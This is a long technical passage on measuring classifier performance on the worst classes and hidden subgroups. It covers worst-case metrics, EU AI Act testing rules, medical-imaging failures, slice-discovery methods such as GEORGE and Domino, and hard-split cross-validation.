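A test set always contains one set of group labels, the correct classes, so worst-case figures for classes need no new data, as *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* points out. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023), which studies a family of models that match images to written descriptions, defines several such figures. If Acc₁ to Accₙ are the accuracies on the N classes, then

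worst-class accuracy = min(Acc₁, …, Accₙ)

Worst@k = the average of the k lowest class accuracies

Worst@10, the accuracy on the ten worst classes, is useful when there are many classes. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, a classifier could fail completely on ten of them and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy, but its Worst@10 would be zero.

The same work also uses the harmonic mean (the number of classes, N, divided by the sum of 1/accuracy across classes) and the geometric mean (the Nth root of the product of the accuracies). Both fall to zero if any class accuracy is zero, but the harmonic mean can be much lower when one class is just above zero. If nine classes score 100% and the tenth scores 1%, the ordinary average is 90.1%, the geometric mean 63% and the harmonic mean 9%.

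*Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026), a study of an unconventional way to train neural networks, reports accuracy separately for photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The baseline network was 91.20% accurate overall but only 78.7% accurate on cats, its worst class. Dogs were next at 84.3%, then birds at 88.2%, so the average of the three lowest classes (Worst@3) was 83.7%. The harmonic mean across classes was 90.8%, so close to the ordinary average that it barely reflects a weakness of this size.

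Cats were also the worst class for the other six versions of the network. Across all seven versions, overall accuracy ranged only from 90.95% to 91.36%, while accuracy on cats ranged from 74.5% to 80.2%. The version with the lowest overall accuracy did best on cats.

*Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* extends some of its measures to superclasses, which are groups of related classes. In the baseline results above, accuracy averaged 88.5% for the six animals and 95.3% for the four vehicles. Much of the difficulty came from confusing cats with dogs. The importance of that confusion depends on the use. For example, a system that only has to detect animals on a road could treat cats and dogs as the same.

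With two classes, such as diseased and healthy, worst-class accuracy is the lower of sensitivity and specificity. None of these measures can reveal a group on which the model does poorly if that group contains both classes in similar proportions, like the rare type of scan in the earlier example.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its most detailed testing requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that identify or categorise people by their faces, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the main provisions as they stood after amendments in July 2026. Article 15 requires the provider, usually the developer, to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover performance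 on specific groups of people the system is meant for, but only "when appropriate". They must also mention known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, which would include poor lighting or an old scanner.

Providers must also prepare technical documentation to show the authorities that the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what this documentation must contain, including accuracy for specific groups as well as overall, an explanation of why the chosen metrics are suitable, and signed and dated test reports. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and to consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 10 requires them to look for gaps in their data and to account for the place and setting in which people will use the system.

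These provisions set no minimum accuracy for any group. They also do not specify which groups to test or whether to test combinations of them, so a provider might report on only one attribute at a time.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists by name, such as biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems put on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until the duties apply, a hospital that wants accuracy figures for particular groups may have to make them a condition of purchase.

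Testing by race or health condition requires sensitive personal data, which European law restricts. The same amendments widened an existing exception in European Union law. Both providers and users of an AI system may now process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

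## Finding weak groups that nobody has labelled

An evaluator can measure accuracy on a group only if the test data show which cases belong to it, and often they do not. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and fainter tumours, in the middle of the lung and near its edge. If a classifier regularly misses one of these kinds, an evaluator who has only that label cannot detect the pattern. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues called this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020).

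Their most serious example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on a public collection of chest X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether the X-ray showed a drain.

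They report the results as AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients with a drain are already receiving treatment, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The network was therefore worst at finding the patients who most needed a diagnosis, and 80% of the test cases were of the easier, treated kind. (That mix should give an overall AUC of about 0.91 if all three figures use the same healthy X-rays, so they may not come from exactly the same images.)

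Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found smaller gaps in a hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The detector caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Another network sorted bone and joint X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the network had learned from wrong labels for the rest. This gap probably matters less to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

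Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. They trained a network on the broad classes alone. Its accuracy on the worst subclass was sometimes more than 30 points below its accuracy on the broad class. Because any division of the data will produce some differences by chance, they also shuffled the subclass labels at random. The variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of it was not due to chance. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy fell by 14 points on dolphins but by only 4 on marine mammals as a whole.

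### Labelling, auditing and clustering

The most thorough way to look for hidden groups is to list the subclasses in advance and label them all in the test set, as the researchers did for hip fractures. Doctors can agree on the list, and every developer can report the same figures. But labelling takes a lot of expert time, and the list will omit any group its writers did not think of. The list can also become out of date if a new treatment leaves unexpected marks on the images.

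Auditing errors takes less work. A person compares the classifier's mistakes with its correct answers, looks for a pattern, and labels only the groups that seem suspicious. This method revealed the missing chest drains, which nobody had listed in advance. However, the auditor has to notice the pattern, which is hard if a dangerous group is so rare that it contributes only two or three mistakes.

In clustering, a program groups similar cases so that a person can examine the clusters with high error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the network's internal features, the numbers it computes for each image just before giving its answer. Among the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 84% of images in the low-error cluster but only 17% in the high-error cluster. An auditor comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

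The same method failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Degenerative disease, the weak group, made up 43% of the abnormal cases but only 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. Most of the degenerative cases were in neither cluster.

### Clustering a network's internal features

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a method called GEORGE. The method relies on the fact that a network's answer depends only on its internal features. If two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. When accuracy differs between the groups, their features must therefore differ too, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the groups are to separate.

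To measure hidden stratification, GEORGE works as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. Record its internal features for every case, and compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the cases within each class. The program chooses the number of clusters by how compact and well separated they are, then looks for smaller clusters inside them.
4. Calculate accuracy on each cluster, and take the lowest as an estimate of worst-group accuracy.

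This method requires the correct class labels and access to the inside of the network, which the buyer of a commercial product may not have. It returns clusters without descriptions, so a person has to look at the images in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

Sohoni and colleagues tested the estimate on datasets whose groups they knew but hid from the program. The datasets included Waterbirds, the CelebA face photographs, and a set of handwritten digits from which they had removed most of the eights.

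| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Lowest accuracy on any cluster | True worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

The clusters gave a clear warning on the first two datasets, but they made the worst group look 13 to 16 points better than it was because they mixed it with other examples. On Waterbirds, one cluster reliably captured more than nine tenths of the waterbirds on land, but these birds could make up as little as a fifth of the cluster. The easier images raised its average accuracy.

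Results also depend on which features the program clusters, so an evaluator who finds no weak cluster may have used the wrong ones. With features from a general-purpose image network, the CelebA estimate was 33.9%, much closer to the true 40.3%. But on the other datasets, GEORGE worked better with the classifier's own features. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), a summary of this research, shows that one type of network separated the handwritten digits well while a simpler type mixed them together.

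GEORGE also found groups that the researchers had not been looking for. On a dataset of skin lesion photographs, the classifier had an AUC of 0.957 for telling malignant lesions from benign ones. The clusters showed that about half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. Without those images, the AUC was 0.922. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also found a cluster of mostly benign lesions that doctors could diagnose only with a biopsy. The AUC on such lesions was 0.875.

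### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

Sometimes the attributes that define a weak group are already recorded in the data, but nobody has thought to combine them. A program can search for such groups by dividing the test cases by each attribute, then by pairs and larger combinations, and returning the groups with the highest error rates. Adding a condition never makes a group larger, so once a group falls below a chosen minimum size, the program can skip all narrower versions of it.

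Slice Finder (2019) was an early program of this kind, and SliceLine (2021) made the search fast enough for larger tables. Both need only the attributes and a record of which answers were wrong. Each result is a list of conditions that describes the group, such as "old scanner and over 80".

These programs can find only groups defined by attributes in the records, so they would have found the chest drains only if someone had recorded them. They may also return many versions of the same finding. *CASPER* (2026), a study of testing for systems built on language models, describes a method that searches all combinations and then removes redundant ones.

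A more serious problem is that some of the many combinations will have high error rates by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) ran SliceLine on a language model's answers to 115 questions about documents. The model was wrong on about half of them. SliceLine found a combination of three conditions, including a short document and few named phrases, under which the model was wrong 93% of the time. The researchers also tested 41 single properties of the questions with a stricter method and could not confirm that any was related to errors. The 93% is therefore not enough evidence to report a weakness, although with so few questions, the tests do not rule out a real one.

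### Clustering on features and errors together

Images and sound recordings often have no useful table of attributes. For these, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches by clustering the cases and then generating a written description of each cluster.

Domino first passes each image through a separate network trained on pictures and their captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP turns both images and phrases into lists of numbers, with similar lists for an image and a phrase that describes it.

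The program then clusters the images by these features and by the classifier's results. It looks for the clusters that best fit all the data, where the fit of a case to a cluster is

share of the cluster × fit of the features × (frequency of its true class × frequency of its predicted class)^γ

Both frequencies are measured within the cluster. If γ is zero, the clustering uses only the features, so each cluster contains similar images whether or not the classifier got them right. A larger γ produces clusters in which most cases share a true class and a prediction, such as healthy patients classified as sick.

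To describe a cluster, Domino averages the features of the cluster's images and subtracts the average features of its most common class. It then compares the result with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest one. For a cluster of cats photographed outdoors, subtracting the average features of cats should leave something close to "outdoors".

Domino does not need access to the classifier's internals, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product. But it needs a network that was trained on captioned images and suits the data, and it can only return phrases from its list. A network trained on web captions may also have learned social biases, which could affect the groups Domino finds and how it describes them.

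### How often the searches succeed

To test these methods, researchers plant a weak group in a dataset, or use one they already know about, and check whether the program finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the planted groups were rare in the training data, some lacked a misleading cue that the classifier relied on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found the planted group in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first described the group correctly for 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the type.

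When the weakness came from a misleading cue, Domino did worse than a simple method that sorts cases by true class and predicted class. The simple method probably works because such a cue leads to one kind of mistake, so the false positives contain most of the weak group. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give users a false sense of security.

A newer comparison comes from Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*. They used four datasets, each with two known weak groups. MetaShift has cats that are mostly indoors and dogs that are mostly outdoors, and MNIST-Sum asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. For each known group, they took the best-matching cluster and counted how many of its ten most typical cases really belonged to the group:

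| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53% | 61% | 75% | 44% |
| GEORGE | 34% | 55% | 64% | 33% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Simple clustering (k-means) | 5% | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| CB-SLICE, on its own type of model | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |

HiBug2 generates readable concepts for the images and searches combinations of those concepts. Spotlight looks for groups of similar images where the classifier's loss is high.

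The new method CB-SLICE works only on classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, such as "red wing" or "lake background", and then use them to choose a class. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, clusters the mistakes by the classifier's predictions for those concepts, and returns the concepts that best describe each cluster. On the same type of model, Domino scored between 44% and 72%, and GEORGE matched CB-SLICE on MetaShift.

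CB-SLICE had an advantage in this test because Konforti and colleagues had supplied labels for the attributes that defined the known groups, such as the background in Waterbirds. An evaluator with those labels could have found the weak groups by searching combinations of attributes. The results do not show that CB-SLICE could find a group defined by an attribute nobody had labelled, and Konforti and colleagues note that it may work less well when the concepts are incomplete.

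The scores also make all the methods look better than they would be in practice. The test uses the right answers to pick the best match, but an evaluator with up to 20 clusters does not know which of them matches a real weak group. The ten most typical cases in a cluster also may not represent the rest. On Waterbirds, about half of the typical cases in Domino's best clusters belonged to the known weak groups, but only 5% of all the cases in those clusters did. An evaluator who measured accuracy on such a cluster would learn almost nothing about accuracy on the weak group. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that these benchmarks seldom measure how much of a known group a program recovers because one group may correspond to several clusters, or several groups to one, so the answer depends on how the researchers match them.

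### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

In most medical data, nobody knows what the hidden groups are. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* therefore tested a simplified version of Domino on data with unusually rich records. The researchers trained a network to detect an enlarged heart in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They formed 15 clusters from one part of the data, then assigned 22,281 separate test images to those clusters. Unlike the original Domino, their version did not use the true classes, so a hospital could assign new patients to a cluster before knowing their diagnosis.

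Accuracy on groups from the patient records, such as age, sex and type of X-ray view, ranged from 80% to 94%. On the discovered clusters it ranged from 61% to 92%. But accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to which clusters were dangerous, as these examples show:

| Cluster, with its most distinctive features | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 94% |
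| Men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% |
| Patients with tubes or other support devices | 91% | 15% | 98% |
| Images that the network mostly called negative | 90% | 17% | 97% |
| Images that the network mostly called positive | 61% | 98% | 2% |

In the cluster with support devices, the network missed 85% of the enlarged hearts but was still 91% accurate. These figures imply that only about 8% of the patients in that cluster had an enlarged heart. Among 1,000 such patients, the network would find about 13 of 84 enlarged hearts and correctly clear about 898 of the other 916 patients. A program that always answered "not enlarged" would be slightly more accurate, so the accuracy paradox also occurs within this single cluster.

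If a hospital ranked the clusters by accuracy, it would first investigate the one with 61% accuracy. But the network found nearly every enlarged heart in that cluster, and its mistakes were false alarms. The clusters in which it missed most of the disease would have some of the highest accuracies, so the hospital would investigate them late. An evaluator should therefore calculate sensitivity and specificity within each group, and decide which kind of error matters more before ranking the groups.

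The low sensitivities also need caution, because the program used the network's predictions to form the clusters. A cluster containing only images that the network had classified as negative would have a sensitivity of zero by definition, even if the network was no worse at recognising disease in those patients. Some of the differences in the table must come from this. AUC does not depend on the threshold between positive and negative predictions, and only one of the 15 clusters had an AUC significantly different from that of the remaining images. This was the cluster of mostly positive predictions, which had an AUC of 0.67.

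To test the program on groups they already knew, the researchers added a bright vertical line or a hospital tag to some of the X-rays, mostly those showing the disease. The program separated all four combinations of the two marks. The marks were designed to have a strong effect, so the test does not show whether the program can find subtler groups.

On the real data, the researchers compared each cluster with the patient records to see what its members had in common. Some clusters matched a recognisable feature, such as the direction of the X-ray, but others remained unexplained. Two clusters with similar records differed by 24 points in sensitivity. When the researchers replaced CLIP's image features with those of a network trained on medical images and text, four of the 15 clusters were associated with lung disease, whereas none had been before. An evaluator who runs only one search may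 therefore miss groups that another search would find.

### When patient records are missing

Many hospitals would not have such records to compare. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose CAPRA, a method that estimates the missing attributes from the images themselves. An evaluator chooses attributes in advance, such as age band, sex and image quality, and trains a model to predict each one. The evaluator then uses a small set of images with known attributes to correct the predicted probabilities. For example, if a model predicts "over 65" with 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, the correction lowers its confidence.

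CAPRA keeps these probabilities instead of assigning each patient to a single group. It gives most weight to attributes that it can predict reliably and that seem to affect the classifier's errors. Its results come with names, unlike the clusters from GEORGE, but it can only examine attributes that someone has listed and that leave some trace in the image.

Li and colleagues tested it on retinal photographs, images of skin lesions and chest X-rays. The largest performance gap was between age groups for the retina (18.2 points) and between parts of the body for skin lesions (50.3 points), so a list of attributes that works for one kind of image may not suit another. On the retinal photographs, records for just 2% to 5% of the data gave most of the benefit.

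CAPRA's groups agreed with the recorded attribute most closely linked to failure for 83% of the retinal images, 82% of the skin images and 71% of the chest X-rays. That sounds fairly accurate, but it was not enough to measure the gaps between groups:

| Images | Gap between groups, using true records | Gap using CAPRA's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | 4.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Skin lesions | 33.4 points | 10.8 points |
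| Chest X-rays | 6.3 points | 22.5 points |

Random mistakes in assigning patients to groups would make a gap look smaller. If two equally large groups differed by 20 points and CAPRA put a fifth of each into the other, the measured gap would be 12 points. But the mistakes may not be random. A blurred photograph makes both the diagnosis and the patient's age harder to judge. If many blurred photographs end up in the same age group, that group will look worse than it is.

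CAPRA can therefore suggest which attributes to investigate, but a hospital needs real records for at least a sample of patients to measure the gap. Li and colleagues say that the estimated attributes are not a substitute for true ones, and that more tests at other hospitals are needed. They also used CAPRA's groups to retrain classifiers, which raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other comparison, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5% for the method that had already done best on chest X-rays.

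### Testing a discovered group on fresh data

A description of a cluster is a guess about what its members share. In the chest X-ray study, the network found 10% of enlarged hearts in a cluster described as men with a high body mass index. The researchers suggest sending all such men to a doctor for a second look, but the description may not pick out the patients whom the network fails. Across all men in the patient records, the network found 48% of enlarged hearts, and across all very obese patients it found 47%, both about the same as overall. The study does not report the figure for very obese men. Similarly, the medical image features produced a cluster of older patients with a sensitivity of 17%, but sensitivity among all patients over 60 was 45%.

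The evaluator should write down a description of the suspected weak group, then test it on cases that were not used to find the group. The description must be clear enough for someone to apply without seeing the classifier's answers. That person marks which new cases fit, and the evaluator compares the classifier's performance on those cases with its performance on the rest. This is especially important for a method like CB-SLICE, which clusters only mistakes. Accuracy on its clusters is always zero, so the evaluator needs the new cases to measure how well the classifier does on all cases that fit the description.

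Repantis and colleagues show how much a difference in error rates can shrink when it is checked on new questions. In one analysis, they used part of their set of 115 questions to compare a language model's error rates across 34 properties. Questions with a high density of named phrases stood out, with an error rate 36 points lower than the other questions. On the questions they had held back, the difference was only 5 points. In another test, they deliberately made some questions harder by requiring more steps to find the answer. The difference between these and the other questions also shrank, from 67 points to 48, but remained large.

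JANUS is a proposed two-stage procedure that first compares the observed differences with those that arise after shuffling the properties at random, and then requires a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the held-back data. In simulations based on the 115 questions, with no real patterns present, the first stage alone falsely identified a pattern 23% of the time, and both stages together did so 8.5% of the time. Testing many descriptions at once also calls for a statistical correction.

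A description that fails this test may still be right. In simulations with 160 cases, half of them held back, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 9% of the time. The difference had to reach about 36 points before JANUS confirmed it in four out of five attempts. A hospital worried about a smaller gap will need data from many more patients who fit the description.

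## Testing on the hardest cases and the hardest split

A case can be hard to classify without belonging to any group that a person could name. For example, the largest flowers of a small species may look just like the smallest flowers of a larger one. Such cases lie in the class-overlap area, where cases of different classes are close together. An evaluator can measure a classifier's accuracy in this area separately. An evaluator can also keep the hard cases out of the training data and test a newly trained model on them.

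### Accuracy in the class-overlap area

Many classifiers score each case and predict an upper class if the score is above a threshold and a lower class otherwise. Williams and Kovalerchuk use these scores to locate the area where the classes overlap. Their overlap interval runs from the lowest score of any upper-class case that the classifier put in the lower class to the highest score of any lower-class case that it put in the upper class. The classifier is right about every case in the dataset that scores outside this interval.

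Their example uses 100 flowers from the well-known iris dataset, 50 from each of two similar species, with four measurements per flower. A linear classifier, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results, gets two of the 100 flowers wrong, so its overall accuracy is 98%. Eight flowers score inside the overlap interval, including both of the ones it gets wrong. Accuracy is therefore 75% inside the interval and 100% outside it.

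The lower figure results partly from the method. The interval runs from one mistake to another and contains all of them, so accuracy inside it can never be higher than overall accuracy. By the bound for subsets given earlier, 75% is also the lowest accuracy any eight flowers could have when there are two mistakes in total.

The size of the interval is more informative. It contains only eight flowers, so a user knows that the classifier's mistakes on these data all have scores near the threshold. If one of the two mistakes had an extreme score, the interval might have contained 60 flowers. Accuracy inside it would then have been 96.7%, higher than the actual 75%, but the user would have known much less about which answers to doubt. An evaluator who reports accuracy in the class-overlap area should therefore also report how many cases it contains.

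The interval also applies to new cases, unlike a list of mistakes, because new cases have scores too. An evaluator can set the interval using one dataset, then compare accuracy inside and outside it on another. Williams and Kovalerchuk suggest checking whether the training data give a much narrower interval than the whole dataset. If so, the training data do not represent the hard cases well. They also generated 25 artificial flowers with measurements outside the area where the mistakes occurred. Some still scored inside the interval, so the easy area may be less safe than it appeared from the real flowers. But artificial flowers have no true species, so this test cannot show whether the classifier would be wrong about them.

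Williams and Kovalerchuk then fitted a second linear classifier to the eight hard flowers alone. It classified all eight correctly, which brought the combined model's accuracy to 100% on the full 100 flowers. They argue that this avoids overfitting because the two classifiers together have ten adjustable numbers, or ten flowers per number. A more complex model they compared it with had 1.8 flowers per number.

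However, the second classifier learned its five numbers from only eight flowers. There are 256 ways to assign two species names to eight flowers. By a standard counting formula, a linear classifier with four measurements can separate the names perfectly in 198 of them, unless the points line up in some special way. With randomly assigned names, the classifier would therefore still have had about a 77% chance of a perfect score on these flowers. Testing whether the repair works would require new flowers with scores in the interval.

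*Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024) points out that some mistakes in the class-overlap area cannot be fixed. If two flowers of different species have identical measurements, any classifier that uses only those measurements will get one of them wrong. A developer would need a new measurement, such as colour, to tell them apart.

### How the worst fold depends on the partition

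In cross-validation, too, the result for each fold depends on how many hard cases it contains. Suppose the classifier's answer to each case stays the same however the evaluator divides the data. If the overall error rate is e, the average accuracy of k equal-sized folds is always 1 − e, because moving a mistake from one fold to another lowers one score by as much as it raises the other.

The worst fold can change a great deal. Each fold is a subset with a share of 1/k, so by the same bound as before, its accuracy can be as low as

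max(0, 1 − ke)

| Overall error rate | Lowest possible fold, 5 folds | Lowest possible fold, 10 folds | Lowest possible fold, 20 folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 2% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

If a model gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 2%, and the cases are divided into ten folds of 100, all 20 mistakes could land in one fold, which would then score 80%. The chance of this happening in a random division is less than one in a billion billion. Most often, the worst fold would contain four or five of the mistakes and score 96% or 95%.

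Repeating cross-validation with new random divisions of the data is a poor way to look for the hardest split. The average score hardly changes from one division to the next. In experiments with 250 cases, *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) found that the choice of random division accounted for about 1% of the variance in the average with ten folds, and about 15% with two. Getting nearly the same average every time does not show that the division doesn't matter, because the average would be just as steady if some rare division gave a very low score.

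### When the training data lack the hard cases

In real cross-validation, the model's answers can change with the split, because the evaluator trains a new model for each fold. McDonald and Kovalerchuk (2021) explain the effect with the iris data in *Non-linear Visual Knowledge Discovery with Elliptic Paired Coordinates*. They classify the flowers by drawing rectangles around each species on a chart. If the training data include the flowers from the area where the classes overlap, those flowers show where the edges of the rectangles should go, and the remaining flowers are easy to classify. If all the overlap flowers are in the test data instead, the test is harder, and the model may also be worse because the edges may end up in the wrong place.

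This can happen by chance when a kind of case is rare, as Gorriz warns. Suppose a dataset of 100 cases has only two of some unusual kind. With ten random folds, there is a 9% chance that both will be in the same fold, in which case the model tested on them will have trained on neither.

*Full interpretable machine learning in 2D with inline coordinates* uses a dataset of 683 breast tumours, 444 benign and 239 malignant. Its method draws boxes on a chart, each containing tumours of only one class. Thirteen boxes cover all the tumours, but four of them are very small and together hold only 16 tumours, all benign.

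With ten folds, each fold has about 68 tumours. If all 16 tumours from the small boxes are in one fold, the method cannot find those boxes from the other nine folds, and it may label all 16 as malignant. Accuracy on that fold would then be 52 out of 68, or 76.47%. If the method made no mistakes on the other nine folds, the average would still be 97.65%.

In the most extreme case, the method would also draw the other boxes too small and miss the remaining 52 tumours in the fold. Its accuracy on that fold would be zero, but its average over ten folds would be 90%. Both examples are calculations from stated assumptions, not experimental results.

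An accuracy of zero is very unlikely, because the method could still place most of the boxes correctly using the other 615 tumours. The largest box holds 382 benign tumours, and any fold with the usual proportions would contain about 38 of them. Leaving out a tumour can shrink the box only if that tumour lies at the edge. If fewer than 38 tumours lie there, the method cannot get all 38 wrong.

An experiment on the same data found a smaller but still serious drop. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Self-Service High-Risk Decision-Making*, Recaido and Kovalerchuk (2022) used a chart to pick out 68 tumours from an area where the classes were heavily mixed, then trained eight standard methods on the rest. In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, the methods' average accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 97.2%, and the lowest score on any fold was 89.8%. On the 68 hard tumours, they scored between 79.4%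 and 86.7%.

### Searching for a hard split

There are roughly 10⁹⁵ ways to choose 68 tumours out of 683, so nobody can test them all. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, use the overlap interval to choose a hard test set automatically:

1. Fit a linear classifier to all the data and calculate each case's score.
2. Find the lowest and highest scores among the misclassified cases. If there are no mistakes on one side of the threshold, use the threshold itself as that limit.
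3. If the range between these limits covers more than 90% of the full range of scores, leave out the most extreme cases until it covers 90%.
4. Put every case between the limits into the test set.
5. Train a new linear classifier on the remaining cases, and measure its accuracy on the test set.

They tried this on the breast cancer data and on the ionosphere dataset, which contains 351 radar signals labelled good or bad. The table shows their results, with one row added by calculation:

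| | Breast cancer | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original classifier on all cases | 98.1% | 90.88% |
| Share of cases in the hard test set | 22.4% | 53.28% |
| Accuracy of the original classifier on the hard test set (calculated) | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy of the retrained classifier on the hard test set | 79.74% | 78.61% |

The calculated row separates the effect of choosing hard cases from the effect of retraining. On the ionosphere data, the original classifier made 32 mistakes, and the hard test set had 187 cases. If all 32 mistakes were in that set, the original classifier got 155 of the 187 cases right, or 82.9%. The retrained classifier got 147 right. About eight points of the drop from 90.88% therefore come from choosing the cases around the mistakes, and about four come from training without those cases. On the breast cancer data, the choice of cases accounts for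 about seven points and retraining for about twelve.

This calculation holds only if all the original classifier's mistakes are in the hard test set. Steps 2 and 4 ensure this unless step 3 removed some of them, and Huber and colleagues do not say whether it did. When they fitted a classifier to the 164 ionosphere signals outside the set, it still got one wrong, so the hard set might have missed one of the original classifier's mistakes. If so, the original classifier scored slightly more than 82.9% on the hard set, and retraining accounts for slightly more of the drop.

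The retrained ionosphere classifier had no examples from the difficult area, but it also had fewer than half as many examples in total, and either change could have lowered its accuracy. An evaluator could separate these effects by training another classifier on 164 signals chosen at random and testing it on the other 187. Any further drop on the hard split would be due to which examples were left out of training, not how many.

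The 90.88% exaggerates the drop because it measures accuracy on the signals the classifier learned from. In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, this kind of classifier averaged 85.77%, so the hard split lowers accuracy by about seven points rather than twelve. The lowest of the ten ordinary folds scored 77.14%, below the supposed worst case of 78.61%. That fold had only about 35 signals, so its score is imprecise, but it shows that the algorithm does not necessarily find the hardest split.

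Any split that a search finds gives only an upper limit on the worst accuracy, because a harder split may exist. A better search can lower the estimate a great deal. On the breast cancer data, eight standard methods averaged 82% on the test set that the algorithm chose. Huber and colleagues also picked 50 tumours by eye from a chart, but the methods averaged 98% on these, so the chart did not show which tumours were hard. After they added two attributes calculated from the existing ones and picked another 50 tumours, the average was 51%. An evaluator who had stopped after the first 50 tumours would have concluded that the dataset had no hard split.

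Wagle and Kovalerchuk (2021), in *Self-service Data Classification Using Interactive Visualization and Interpretable Machine Learning*, extend the idea to all ten folds. They rank the cases by how closely they resemble the opposite class, then put the hardest tenth in the first fold, the next hardest in the second, and so on. With this procedure, their method, in which a person draws rectangles on a chart, scored 99.56% on the breast cancer data and 100% on two other datasets.

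These results look much better than the 79% to 87% that Recaido and Kovalerchuk found, but they need careful interpretation. An accuracy of 99.56% over 683 tumours means three mistakes, and if all three were in the hardest fold, that fold scored about 96%. More importantly, the test is valid only if the person drawing the rectangles hasn't seen the test cases. If the chart showed the whole dataset, that person could have drawn the rectangles to fit the hardest tumours, even if those tumours were left out of the training data.

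### The Shannon-function criterion

Developers usually choose between learning methods by comparing their average errors in cross-validation, a practice that *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) describes. In *Enhancing Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms with Visual Means*, Kovalerchuk (2018) uses an idea called the Shannon function to justify using worst-case estimates instead.

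The original idea concerns the cost of solving a problem. *Modeling of Phenomena and Dynamic Logic of Phenomena* (2010) applies it to algorithms that try to reconstruct an unknown function by asking for its value at one point after another. If φ(f, A) is the number of questions that algorithm A needs for function f, the Shannon function is

min over A of (max over f of φ(f, A))

This is the number of questions that the best algorithm needs for the function it finds hardest. To compare learning methods, one replaces the functions with splits of the data, and the number of questions with accuracy. Accuracy is better when it is higher, so the minimum and maximum change places:

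max over A of (min over S of accuracy(A, S))

Suppose one learning method scores 98%, 97% and 84% on three splits of the data into training and test sets, and another scores 93%, 92% and 91%. The first has a higher average, 93% against 92%, but the second is better by the Shannon-function criterion because its lowest score is 91%, compared with 84% for the first. The two criteria also disagreed on real data in Recaido and Kovalerchuk's breast cancer tests.

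The criterion works only if the evaluator limits which splits are allowed. Without limits, a split could put all the benign tumours in the training data and all the malignant ones in the test data. Almost any method would then score zero, so the criterion could not be used to compare methods.

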